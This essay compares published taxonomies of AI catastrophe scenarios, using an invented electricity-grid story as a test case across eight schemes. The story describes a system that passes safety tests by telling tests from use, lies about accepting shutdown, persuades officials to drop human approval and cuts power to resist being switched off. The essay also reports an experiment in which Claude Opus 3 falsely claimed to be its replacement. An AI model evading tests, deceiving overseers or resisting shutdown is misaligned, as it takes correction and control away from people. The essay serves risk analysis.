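# Classifying and comparing overlapping AI catastrophe scenarios

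## What the scenarios are and why they overlap

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how developing or using artificial intelligence could lead, step by step, to harm on a very large scale. Researchers, companies and governments have written many of them. Some begin with a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, others with rival armies that hand decisions to machines, and others with a system that works against the people who built it. Comparing these dangers requires first sorting the scenarios into categories, and there is no standard way to do that. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four: malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that escape human control. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with over a hundred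 contributing experts, use three: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Chin (2025) reviewed many such schemes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and called the choice of categories "fairly subjective".

The scenarios are hard to classify partly because they share elements. The same lie or sales pitch can appear in a scenario about terrorists and in one about a rogue AI.

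### The terms

A scenario runs from a starting condition to a harm. Chin divides scenarios into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For example, an AI model can help make biological weapons (the hazard), someone releases a pathogen (the event), and many people fall ill and die (the consequence). A mechanism is a step that can occur in many scenarios and is not itself an outcome. Deception, for instance, can occur in scenarios involving a fraudster, a government or a malfunctioning machine.

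"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Chin defines it as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order, so an engineered pandemic that killed five million people would count. A minority of catastrophes would also be existential, meaning that they cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues include permanent dystopias in this category, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow.

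Alignment failure means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video-game level. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers later moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, and the researchers could not have detected this from its performance in training.

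In misuse, a person has the harmful goal and deliberately uses an AI system to pursue it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the system may work exactly as its maker designed it. For example, criminals have used AI tools to clone real people's voices and talked company executives into transferring millions.

Persuasion is the use of communication to change someone's beliefs, without force. It need not be dishonest. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-4 argued with people who believed in a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points on average, an effect that was still there two months later. Deception is narrower: it means causing false beliefs in others in order to reach a goal. In another experiment, researchers told the model Claude Opus 3 to defend its assigned goal at all costs and then let it find out that its operators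 planned to replace it. Asked where the new model had gone, it answered that it was the new model. (A third word, manipulation, covers influence that works without the target's full awareness or understanding. It overlaps with both, and researchers disagree about where honest persuasion stops and manipulation begins.)

Finally, persuasion-driven harm is harm AI causes by changing what many people, or a few powerful ones, believe or want. A propaganda campaign that uses AI to persuade a population to go to war would be an example, even if some of its claims were true.

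### A system that deceives its testers and persuades officials

The first half of the story below comes from "Treacherous Turn", a short story in the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. The electricity grid and the officials are additions.

A company trains an AI system to plan over long periods, because customers will pay well for a system that can run a project for months. During training, the system acquires an unintended goal, which is to keep running. It also learns to tell a test from ordinary use. The company believes it is being careful. It runs many safety tests, and whenever the system fails one, the company trains it further until it passes. This teaches the system to pass the tests but doesn't remove the unwanted goal. When the testers ask whether it would accept being switched off, it falsely answers that it would.

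The company sells the system to a national energy ministry, where it forecasts demand and advises the engineers who run the grid. Blackouts become rarer. After a year, the system proposes to control the grid directly, without an engineer approving each instruction. Its case is mostly true, since human approval slows the response to faults and the delays cost money. A minister facing an election hears about household bills and the safety regulator hears about response times, but neither hears that the engineers' approval is also the last practical way to stop the system. The officials agree, and several neighbouring countries, impressed by the results, do the same.

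By now, shutting down the system would cut power to hospitals and waterworks across half a continent. The system protects its hardware from being switched off. When engineers try anyway, it cuts power to their region in midwinter, and a million people die before anyone restores it. In a worse version, people never regain control of the grid or much else, which makes the catastrophe existential.

This story can be classified in four ways, depending on what the analyst looks at. An analyst who sorts by cause will call it alignment failure, because it started with a goal the developers did not intend. One who asks how the system got past the safety tests will call it deception. One who asks how it gained control of the grid might call it persuasion, because the system talked officials into handing over the grid and never broke into anything. One who looks at the outcome will call it loss of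 control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

All four descriptions are right. Alignment failure is the reason the system acted as it did, deception and persuasion are the means it used, and loss of control is the situation people ended up in. A list that presents the four as alternative risks, like flood and earthquake, mixes up causes, means and outcomes.

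Categories in published schemes often overlap. Bengio and colleagues place manipulation in their chapter on malicious use and loss of control in their chapter on malfunctions. Yet their table of capabilities that could help a system escape control includes both deception and persuasion, and they note that much of their evidence on manipulation is also relevant to loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a threat model that lists deception, along with programming and long-term planning, among the abilities that make a misaligned system more dangerous. Scenarios with very different beginnings involve misleading or convincing people because this ability is useful for almost any goal that people might obstruct.

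Small changes to the story could change its category again. If the minister wanted to stay in office for life and secretly instructed the system to seize the grid, the story would be one of misuse, even if the tests, the pitch to the regulator and the blackout all stayed the same. If the minister only gave the system an ambitious goal and very little supervision, and it then went further than the minister wanted, the story would combine misuse and alignment failure, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider plausible. They also describe chains in which one category leads to another. In one, a commercial race leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks or steals its system, and a malicious group gets hold of it. Here the race is a risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe through other scenarios, but it does not cause a catastrophe by itself.

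Authors also define the same labels differently. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared definitions of loss of control for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found that some include failures already happening in current systems, while others implicitly cover only highly advanced or superintelligent ones. In much of the literature, the term is nearly a synonym for the results of misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) disputes this, arguing that enough disruption could cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. A society that slowly hands its decisions to obedient software might be another example, even if the software has no unintended goal.

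### Three questions that people run together

"Is AI persuasion a bigger danger than alignment failure?" sounds like one question and contains at least three.

Comparing these scenarios involves three separate questions. The first is which scenarios count as persuasion and which as alignment failure. The grid example shows that definitions settle this, and that a scenario may fit several categories at once. The second is how large the danger is in each category once the categories are defined. This is an empirical question, though it may be hard to answer. The third is where an additional researcher or million dollars would do the most good.

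Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) describes the division of the space as "a bit confusing". Barnes judges persuasion to be a significantly smaller threat than alignment failure but still thinks work on it could be well worthwhile if the problem is fairly tractable. A small danger that can be reduced cheaply can deserve money before a large one that nobody knows how to reduce. The best intervention may also belong to a different category from the cause. In the story, a way to detect false answers in safety tests would have stopped the disaster early, but so would a law requiring engineers to keep the power to overrule the system, even though the law would not have fixed the alignment failure.

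How a scenario is classified does affect effort in one way, because people tend to look for remedies under the category they have chosen. For intentional harm, Chin lists measures such as verifying customers' identities. This makes sense against criminals but would not help in the grid scenario, where the customer is a reputable ministry with good intentions.

### What "size" can mean

The word "risk" is ambiguous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four uses: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. The "size" of a risk commonly means either of the last two, but it can also mean severity alone. Kasirzadeh illustrates the fourth use with a medical chatbot. If it gives wrong advice in 1 per cent of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

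Ranking catastrophes by probability and ranking them by expected deaths can put the same two dangers in opposite orders. In an invented example, danger A has a 5 per cent chance of killing exactly a million people, and danger B has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, roughly eight billion people. A is five times as likely as B. But A's expected deaths are 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000, while B's are 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million, which is 1,600 times as many. Both rankings are correct. Many writers would add that extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, which widens the gap by an amount that depends on one's ethics rather than on measurement.

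An estimate of the chance of extinction cannot be compared directly with an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. Suppose one study gives persuasion a 5 per cent chance of causing at least a million deaths, and another gives alignment failure a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Extinction would also kill more than a million people, so the second estimate implies that alignment failure has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing that many deaths. The chance could be 1 per cent or 20 per cent, so the two estimates don't show whether persuasion or alignment failure is more likely to kill a million people. Comparing them requires estimates for the same threshold over the same period.

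Deaths are not the only measure of severity, either. The permanent dictatorship included in the definition of existential catastrophe might kill fewer people than a bad pandemic, and would be harmful mostly because it never ended. *The Loss of Control Playbook* separates severity from persistence for a similar reason. It plots twelve published scenarios on both, using economic impact as a proxy and scales from 0 to 100 that it calls arbitrary. Because the scales are arbitrary, the plot can help sort scenarios by degree but can't show that one is twice as bad as another.

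### How bad sorting distorts the picture

Overlapping headings do no harm in a library catalogue, where a book can have several subjects. They do harm when someone adds them up. Imagine that the story of the grid has a 2 per cent chance of coming true and that no other AI catastrophe is possible. Four teams study alignment failure, deception, persuasion and loss of control, and each correctly reports 2 per cent. A reader who adds the four figures gets 8 per cent, four times the real danger, although no team has made a mistake. (How much of the 2 per cent to credit to each cause, when the disaster needed all of them, is a further problem with its own rules.)

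Headings can also be too narrow. If "persuasion" covers only people who use AI to spread propaganda, the grid story doesn't count, because no human in it set out to manipulate anyone. A table built on that definition could show persuasion as a minor danger. Even if that were accurate under the definition, it would mislead an official who wanted to know whether to worry about being talked into things by an AI.

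Kasirzadeh argues that the usual picture of existential risk from AI, a sudden and decisive takeover, leaves out a gradual route. In this route, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption wear down institutions for years, until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in sum. An estimate that used Ord's definition would give the gradual route a probability of zero, however likely it actually is.

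## Classifications drawn up by argument

Ord's definition excludes gradual collapse before anyone has looked at a case. An author's starting question can shape a whole classification in the same way. Sorting the same catastrophe stories by who intended the harm produces different categories from sorting them by speed. Many authors have picked a question, reasoned out the possible answers and made each answer a category. Others start from documents, as the MIT AI Risk Repository does by collecting risks that have already been published. Regulators and companies draw their categories with legal duties or internal policies in mind.

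### Where the danger comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophes by source into four categories: malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AI. Malicious use is intentional, while races arise from the environment in which companies or armies compete. Organisations cause harm by accident, and the danger from a rogue AI comes from the system itself. Google DeepMind's 2025 scheme, one of many that Chin lists, has four similar categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Judging by the labels, misuse corresponds to malicious use and misalignment to rogue AI, while structural risks at least include races.

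The practical reason to sort by source is that different sources need different remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest countering malicious use with better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. They suggest audits and stronger information security to prevent organisational accidents.

A catastrophe can have several sources, so it can fall into more than one of these categories. The grid story is a case of rogue AI, but it also looks like one of organisational failure, because the developers retrained the system until it passed their tests.

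Hendrycks and colleagues discuss persuasive AI under malicious use, where people use it to spread propaganda, and deception under rogue AI, where a system appears to be under control when it isn't. The grid system's pitch to the minister combines elements of both categories, because a rogue AI did the persuading.

### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by accountability instead. (The title is short for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI.) They start with any harm that AI technology causes on the scale of a whole society and put up to five questions to it, in a fixed order:

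1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the harm? If not, it is Type 4, "willful indifference".
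5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Each question is answered yes or no, so every harm falls into exactly one type, provided that someone can answer the questions. Type 1 covers cases with no identifiable creators, which the other types would miss because questions about what the creators expected make no sense there. Critch and Russell criticise an older taxonomy for assuming that there are always identifiable creators. Their real example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Their fictional example is a "production web" of automated companies that mine, build and ship for each other. It eventually needs no human input, and it uses up farmland and drinking water although no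 single company set out to do so.

In the grid story, one company created the system, so the answer to question 1 is yes. A company that sells a planning system to an energy ministry presumably expects it to have a major impact. If it thought of the product as a modest forecasting tool, the sorting would stop at Type 2. The company trusted its safety tests and did not expect a substantial risk, so the story is Type 3. If the managers had known that the tests were weak and sold the system anyway, the story would be Type 4, even though the unintended goal, the lie and the deaths would be the same. All five questions are about the creators, not about what the AI system was trying to do, so alignment failure is not a type here and could occur in any of the first four.

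Persuasion also appears under more than one type in Critch and Russell's stories. In a Type 2 story, more than half of people in their twenties come to use a chatbot for personal advice. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and because whole groups of friends get the same advice, many leave their jobs or colleges together. The story is Type 2 because nobody expected the bot to become so popular. In a Type 3 story, an email assistant gets better feedback when it makes its users nervous, so it learns to do that, and over several years a large part of the population becomes distrustful. In both, AI does harm by changing what very many people believe or want, and the stories are classified differently only because of what the developers had expected. Deception also comes up under Type 3, where a system that learns entirely from users' approval may trick them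 into thinking it is more helpful than it is.

Critch and Russell acknowledge that a classification tree can be exhaustive and still have no analytical value. For example, one could sort all harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

### Who meant to kill

Two years later, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) published *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which has a narrower subject. It deals only with omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans, and classifies cases by whether the killing was intended and, if so, by whom. The five categories, in order, are unintentional omnicide, then intentional omnicide by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, and by AI itself.

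Critch and Tsimerman classify an omnicide as intentional even if nobody intended to kill everyone. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who kills bystanders while committing a murder is guilty of murdering them too. They count it as intentional omnicide by states if two countries program their drone fleets to retaliate across a border and the retaliation escalates until hardly anybody is alive.

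Any omnicide falls into at least one of the five categories, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, assuming that only states, institutions, individuals and AI systems can have intentions. The four intentional categories can overlap with each other, because several parties may intend to kill at once, but not with the unintentional category. Critch and Tsimerman therefore put each case in the first category in the list that it fits.

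In an invented case, a dictator orders an AI system to design a pathogen for use against a neighbouring country. The system has its own reasons for wanting people dead, so it makes the pathogen far more contagious than the dictator asked, and almost everyone dies. An analyst going down the list rules out unintentional killing, then finds that a state intended to kill and assigns the case to states. The analyst never considers the AI's intention, though most of humanity would have survived without it. Because the analyst stops at the first match under this rule, no case can have two categories, which makes the list a partition.

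Any other order would also have produced a partition, but with categories of different sizes. Imagine three possible futures, one in which only a state intends to kill, one in which only an AI system does, and one in which both do, as in the case of the dictator. If states come before AI on the list, the state category contains two of these futures and the AI category contains one. Putting AI first reverses those counts, though the futures are the same. How the rule affects probabilities depends on how one counts causes that act together. In the published order AI comes last, so its category contains only the cases in which no human meant to kill anyone. Using that category to measure the danger from AI systems that want people dead would leave out every case in which a human wanted that too.

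The questions can also be hard to answer, even for stories written to illustrate them. In the unintentional story, machines gradually take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels, and most people starve. The machines also kill some violent protesters as pests, which is surely intentional. Critch and Tsimerman still call the omnicide unintentional, presumably because hunger causes nearly all of the deaths. In the story about institutions, a government sends its military against a robotics company, and armed conflicts between companies and governments follow. Then another company releases pathogens. A strict reader of the earliest-category rule might classify that story under states.

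The grid story as told falls outside this classification because a million deaths is not omnicide. Suppose instead that the system controlled the whole world's power supply and almost everyone died when it cut the power. The story's category would depend on why the system did so. If its goal was to kill the engineers, the story belongs in the last category, intentional omnicide by AI. If its goal was only to disable the equipment they were using against it, and the deaths were a side effect, the story belongs in the first. Any surviving investigators might have no way to find out which goal it had.

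Persuasion and deception occur throughout the stories, but neither is a category here. In the unintentional story, AI politicians win public debates, and robots are trained by their makers to argue for their own rights. In the AI story, a social media system sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company and convinces him to hand over that company's source code. The robotics company secretly attacks its own government's computers to distract attention from something it has done.

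### How fast and how bad

Kasirzadeh sorts scenarios by their pace and the shape of their causal path, calling sudden takeover "decisive" and the slow erosion of institutions "accumulative". Manipulation and deception are among the social risks that could accumulate. In this classification, persuasion is one of many risks that could together cause a collapse, even if none would alone.

Many scenarios start slowly and end fast. Chin uses the flash crash as a precedent for *gradual* loss of control because, although the market fell in minutes, the move to automated trading had taken years. In the worse version of the grid scenario, where people never regain control, there is also a gradual handover before the sudden blackout. "Decisive" is probably the better label for it, since a single system's action does the damage and the grid had been getting more reliable until then. But someone who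 cared mostly about the years of growing dependence could argue for the other label.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from Apollo Research, sorts scenarios into three degrees of severity. "Deviation" means some harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at enormous cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben, Ortega and Pistillo built these categories partly from a review of 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost.

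Deviation ends at a cost of about $1.4 billion, a threshold the team took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios exceed it, with costs ranging from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The team wanted to measure severity and persistence separately, but they found too little about persistence in the literature, so they used the same cost estimate for both. The plot therefore has only one dimension in practice, and disasters that cost the same appear at the same point regardless of how long they last.

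The team also gave each of the 12 scenarios a threat category based on its outcome, because most had "multiple, often cascading, mechanisms" that the team found largely impossible to separate consistently. Four scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in failures of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, cyberattack, economic disruption and human manipulation. The count is a poor measure of manipulation's importance, because it leaves out any manipulation that occurs on the way to another outcome. The proportions also depend on which scenarios people write and which of those have a cost that someone can estimate. The team suspects that extinction is over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

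The grid scenario is at least Bounded, because it kills a million people and cuts off power across a region. The worse version would probably be Strict because it never ends, although humanity does not go extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) handles such cases by treating existential catastrophe as a set of endpoints, with literal extinction and the collapse of civilisation counted separately.

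### Several dimensions at once

An analyst who doesn't want to choose between these questions can answer several of them for every scenario. Chin does this with seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone meant the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want
- entity: whether the risk comes from humans, from AI or from the two combined
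- polarity: whether a single agent causes the harm or several agents cause it by interacting
- linearity: whether one thing leads to the next, or feedback loops and cascades are involved
- reach: whether the harm stays with those who take part in the activity or spills over to others
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect, as when AI causes mass unemployment and the unemployment causes political unrest

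Entity has three possible values and the other six dimensions have two each, so there are 3 × 2⁶ = 192 possible profiles. Chin fills in profiles for six commonly discussed risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin sometimes enters "variable" where a dimension could take more than one value.

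For each risk, Chin also maps a pathway from hazard to harm. In gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI systems that are good at many kinds of work. Companies adopt them widely, and the systems displace people from jobs, which is the event. People who can no longer earn a living struggle to pay for basic needs, and the consequence is that humans lose their autonomy. Laying out the steps helps show where someone could intervene. Most people want capable AI, so there is little prospect of removing the hazard. Chin's measures therefore come later in the pathway, and involve managing how AI enters the economy and making sure that people's needs are met. For sudden loss of control, the measures come at the start, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research, because there may be nothing left to do once a hostile superintelligence exists.

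Scenarios that seem different can have similar profiles. Sudden loss of control and an attack with a biological weapon agree on five of the seven dimensions: the AI is competent, there is a single agent, the path is linear, and the harm is internalised and first-order. They differ in who acts and in whether the act has to be intentional. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, put a rogue AI and a terrorist with a chatbot in separate chapters.

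Filling in the profile takes judgement. Chin gives biological attacks an internalised reach, meaning the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity, which is hard to reconcile with an epidemic among strangers. Chin describes both the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the discussion, but lists the same risk as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin concedes that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

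None of the seven dimensions covers how the harm comes about, so a scenario's profile doesn't show persuasion or deception. (Chin does mention that AI could alter people's beliefs as a side effect, in a short note on risks that resemble geopolitical conflict.) An easy fix is to add an eighth dimension that lists every mechanism in each scenario. The grid story's profile would then include both persuasion and deception, and nobody would have to choose between them.

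### Sorting the ways humanity survives

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail. The first premise fails if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if extremely powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it (oversight).

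Cappelen and colleagues picture these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity survives if any one layer holds. They use this approach partly to shift the burden of proof. Stories of destruction tend to sound speculative, and critics can stop at that objection. Cappelen and colleagues want an optimist to say which layer will hold and defend that answer against problems specific to it. A ban, for instance, would need agreement among rivals who each gain from continuing to develop AI. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years.

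The layers could overlap. Humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway, and this could count as either kind of plateau. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each layer's chance of success assuming that all the earlier ones have failed. They give the example of a person stranded on an island to which two companies may each send a boat. If both boats arrive and the person boards one, it hardly matters which company gets the credit. The chance of rescue can be calculated from the chance that the first company sends a boat and the chance that the second does if the first doesn't.

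An example with invented numbers shows the similarity to the earliest-category rule. Suppose each company independently has a 50 per cent chance of sending a boat. The chance of rescue is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or 75 per cent. If cases with two boats are credited to the company listed first, that company accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points and the other for 25. Reversing the list swaps these two figures but leaves the total unchanged. Cappelen and colleagues mostly need the total, so the order doesn't matter for their purpose, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know which company was more useful.

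Persuasion is unusual in this scheme because it can help humanity survive. One route to a ban is for AI systems themselves to talk humanity into it, perhaps because they do not want improved versions of themselves to exist. Deception could help too, since people who wanted a ban might fake an AI accident to frighten the public. But a system that lies well is harder to oversee, and Cappelen and colleagues mention lie detectors for AI as a possible oversight tool.

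However, the scheme can't distinguish between catastrophes, and Cappelen and colleagues didn't design it to. All four layers have failed whenever AI destroys humanity, so all stories of destruction fall into the same category. The grid story does too, if it counts as destruction at all. Cappelen and colleagues exclude cases in which AI holds political control but people keep a good deal of personal autonomy, so even the worse version of the story qualifies only if life under the system leaves people without meaningful choices.

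### One story in eight schemes

The table puts the placements side by side. "Worse version" means the one in which people never regain control.

| Scheme | Sorted by | The grid story | Persuasion | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of the danger | Rogue AI, plus an organisational failing | Under malicious use, as propaganda | Under rogue AI |
| Google DeepMind | Source of the danger | Misalignment | No category | No category |
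| Critch and Russell | What the creators expected and intended | Type 3, "worse than expected" | In stories of several types | Under Type 3 |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Who intended to kill | Outside the scheme; if almost everyone died, the first or the last category | No category; occurs in several stories | No category; occurs in several stories |
| Kasirzadeh | Pace and causal path | Worse version: probably decisive | One of many accumulating risks | One of many accumulating risks |
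| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Severity and persistence | Bounded; worse version probably Strict | One scenario in twelve ends in manipulation | Not recorded |
| Chin | Seven dimensions | Unintentional, competent, AI, single agent, linear, first-order; reach doubtful | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Which protection holds | Worse version: all four fail, if people lose their autonomy | A possible route to a ban | A possible route to a ban; an obstacle to oversight |

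Alignment failure is a main category in the two schemes that sort by source, where it is called rogue AI or misalignment. None of the eight schemes has persuasion or deception as a main category. They appear as examples, as contributing risks or, once, in the case of manipulation, as an outcome. Readers therefore can't compare persuasion with alignment failure by looking up two entries in one scheme. If persuasion means only propaganda that people spread on purpose, it is a kind of misuse and a separate source of danger from alignment failure. Under any wider definition, the two overlap.

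### What argument alone can settle

Argument can prove that a classification covers everything it is meant to cover. For example, every harm either had identifiable creators or did not, and no data is needed to show this. But the proof applies only to the chosen subject. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because nobody in that scenario is killed, and they apologise in case this is a mistake. Chin's list of six risks was not meant to be complete.

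A test story is a good way to check a classification's consistency. The grid story fits two of Hendrycks and colleagues' categories, and it can belong at either end of Critch and Tsimerman's list, depending on a motive that nobody can observe. Finding such problems does not require a forecast, and rewording a category or adding a rule can fix many of them.

Argument is enough to rank two categories by probability when one contains the other. For example, existential catastrophes cannot be more probable than catastrophes in general. But argument is not enough to rank misuse against alignment failure, since neither contains the other. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, and the team at Apollo Research declines to say how likely its scenarios are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), the field's term for the probability of an existential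 catastrophe from AI, and that each estimate reflects one person's judgement.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying together the chances that each of the four layers fails. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10 per cent chance of holding, once the earlier ones have failed, gets 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A strong optimist who gives each layer 90 per cent gets 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. The two results differ by a factor of more than 6,000, although the structure of the calculation is the same.

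The structure rules out some combinations of beliefs. A person who gives each layer an even chance of holding is committed to a P(doom) of 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent, and can't consistently call the danger negligible. To get below 1 per cent with four equally good layers, each would need a better than 68 per cent chance of holding after the others had failed. Cappelen and colleagues think this much confidence in every layer is unreasonable. That is a judgement about science, politics and engineering, and the classification would be just as sound if they were wrong.

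## Classifications built from published risks and recorded incidents

Cappelen and colleagues chose their four layers by reasoning, before looking at any collection of cases. A classification can also start from the cases. A team writes down a rule for what to include, gathers every paper or event that meets it, gives each one labels from a fixed list (social scientists call this coding) and counts the labels. Others can then check the result by repeating the search and recoding a sample.

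The meaning of the numbers depends on whether they count papers or incidents. Papers show which dangers people have written about, while incident records show what has gone wrong, but only where somebody noticed and reported it.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that other authors have described. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked the people who wrote them what else to include, and followed citations in both directions. They copied every risk from each document, with quotations and page numbers.

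The first version, in 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents. By March 2025 the team had added 22 documents, bringing the total to 1,612 risks, and a later version has more than 1,700 from 74 documents. If the entries from the first 43 documents stayed the same, the next 22 contributed 835 risks, or about 38 each, compared with 18 each for the earlier ones. A longer list doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, because authors divide risks differently. One may write "manipulation" where another has separate entries for political advertising, romance scams and fake reviews, and the database then counts one risk from the first and three from the second.

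Slattery and colleagues hoped to merge the published schemes into one, but found that schemes organized by cause were incompatible with those organized by hazard or harm. For example, "Diffusion of responsibility", the first of Critch and Russell's types, has no counterpart in a list that runs from misuse to noisy training data. The team therefore built two taxonomies and coded the risks with both.

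The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by its cause (a human or an AI system), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" value for unclear cases. AI systems cause 41 per cent of the 1,612 risks and humans cause 39 per cent. Intentional risks make up 34 per cent of the total and unintentional risks 35 per cent, while the remaining 31 per cent are unclear. Sixty-two per cent of the risks arise after deployment and 13 per cent before.

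These percentages reflect how the sources describe risks, because the coders recorded each risk as its source presented it, without further interpretation. Suppose one paper attributes the million deaths in the grid scenario to a system that deliberately cuts the power to protect itself. The labels would be AI, intentional and post-deployment. If another paper attributes the same deaths to a company that trained an unsafe system and failed to notice, all three labels change to human, unintentional and pre-deployment. So AI's narrow lead over humans in the database is no evidence about which would be responsible for more catastrophes.

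The domain taxonomy sorts by subject. To build it, the team took the existing classification that fitted best, tried it on the collected risks, changed it wherever a risk had no place, and repeated this until it worked. The result has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. (Researchers later asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a survey that MIT Sloan describes, using the same categories.) Persuasion and deception are spread over several of them:

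| Subdomain | Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7% | 48% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 4% | 25% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Malicious actors and misuse | 6% | 51% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Malicious actors and misuse | 5% | 40% |
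| False or misleading information | Misinformation | 3% | 37% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Misinformation | 1% | 16% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Human-computer interaction | 4% | 32% |

The category in the top row is the closest in the database to alignment failure. Its definition includes manipulation and deception as methods a misaligned system might use. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" also includes deception and persuasion, and it covers harm caused by malicious people, misaligned systems or systems that fail.

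### What happens to a risk that belongs in two domains

The coders assign each risk only to the domain that fits it best. This prevents double counting, like that of the reader who added up four reports about the same grid disaster and got 8 per cent. The shares of the seven domains add up to 99 per cent because of rounding.

Giving each risk only one label discards a second label that also fits. A paper might describe a misaligned system that persuades a government to give it control of the power supply. A coder would probably decide that the system's goals matter most and put the risk in the top row of the table. The risk would then not count toward any row about influence or manipulation, even though the system gained control by persuading the government.

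An invented database of 100 risks shows how much this can matter. In 40 of them people spread propaganda with AI, in 30 a misaligned system does harm without persuading anybody, and in the other 30 a misaligned system does harm by persuading people. If the coders consider the system's goals more relevant in all the mixed cases, they count 40 risks under persuasion and 60 under alignment failure. If they consider persuasion more relevant, the counts are 70 and 30. Persuasion is present in 70 of the risks and alignment failure in 60, but neither table would show both totals. Critch and Tsimerman's list has the same weakness, but the order of its categories decides every mixed case in advance, whereas two careful coders can disagree about which category is "most relevant".

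The same difficulty affects the real figures. If persuasion means only "disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale", it accounts for 6 per cent, slightly less than alignment failure at 7 per cent. Adding fraud and targeted manipulation raises its share to 11 per cent. All seven rows together come to 30 per cent, but that total includes alignment failure itself, along with surveillance, plagiarism and much else that involves no persuasion. None of these figures is the share of published risks in which persuasion plays a part. Finding that share would require returning to the quotations, which the database preserves, and noting every mechanism in each risk.

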